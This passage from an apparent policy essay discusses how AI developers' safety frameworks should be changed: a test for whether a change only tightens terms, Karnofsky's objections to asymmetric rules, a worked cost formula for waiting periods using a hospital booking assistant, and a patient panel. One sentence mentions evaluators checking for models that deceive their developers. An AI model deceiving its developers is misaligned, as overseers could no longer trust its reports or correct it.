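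Such a rule needs a test for the direction of a change. Let P be the set of everything the terms permit. A change only tightens the terms if

P(new) ⊆ P(old)

which means that the new terms permit nothing that the old ones forbade. Anthropic's exclusion of insiders fails this test, because it allowed weaker security than before. Version 3.0 was mixed. The Risk Reports were an extra duty and could have started immediately, while the end of the pause promise would have gone through the slower procedure. Karnofsky argues against splitting the package. He thinks staff can't work toward the old targets and the new Roadmap at once, and that the old promise would have distorted the Risk Reports.

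The main objection to asymmetric rules, which is also his wider argument, is that they preserve mistakes. Anthropic's original three-month testing interval led to rushed tests, and under an asymmetric rule the company would have needed outside consent to extend it. Restrictions would also accumulate, because they would be easy to add and slow to remove. A company that foresaw this might avoid adopting useful safeguards.

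The delay has a cost that the authority can estimate. Suppose it wants clerks to stop approving cancellations. Let q be the chance that the change is a mistake that the waiting period would catch, H the harm that catching it would prevent, R the daily cost of keeping the restriction and D the length of the wait in days. The wait is worthwhile if

q × H > (1 − q) × R × D

If 33 clerks cost €200 a day each, R is €6,600. A 60-day wait then costs €396,000. With a 10% chance of catching a mistake, H has to exceed about €3.6 million. That is plausible if wrong cancellations delay urgent treatment, but not if the change only affects the wording of reminders. The authority should therefore use the slow procedure only for terms that protect against serious or irreversible harm.

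Two additions would answer much of the rest of the objection. First, new restrictions could lapse after six months unless the authority confirmed them, so that a hasty one wouldn't become permanent. Established safeguards would not lapse this way. Second, the outsider would have to decide by a fixed date and give reasons. Karnofsky wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making policies hard to change in general, and a prompt decision on the merits would serve that aim.

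### Who speaks for the people affected

Patients have no role in any of these procedures. Nor does a hospital that relies on a developer's framework, unless its contract gives it notice of changes and a right to leave. Outside evaluators can't make up for this, because they mostly examine dangers such as models that deceive their developers. They are unlikely to check whether patients who need long appointments now wait longer.

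People affected by a system also disagree about in which direction its terms should change. Many patients would gladly let the assistant cancel and rebook without a clerk, but those who can't easily read its messages may need the clerk most. People endangered by the misuse of a general chatbot may never have used it, so a vote among its users would leave them out.

The health authority could appoint a paid panel that includes patients from small or vulnerable groups. The panel would see error counts for each group, could demand a review, and would have to consent before the authority loosened any safeguard on irreversible actions. Too many decisions might make the panel inattentive, so the authority should bring it only a few a year. The panel would be less representative than the vote on an agent's compute that Chandra and his co-authors propose, but it could refuse to give the assistant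 write access.
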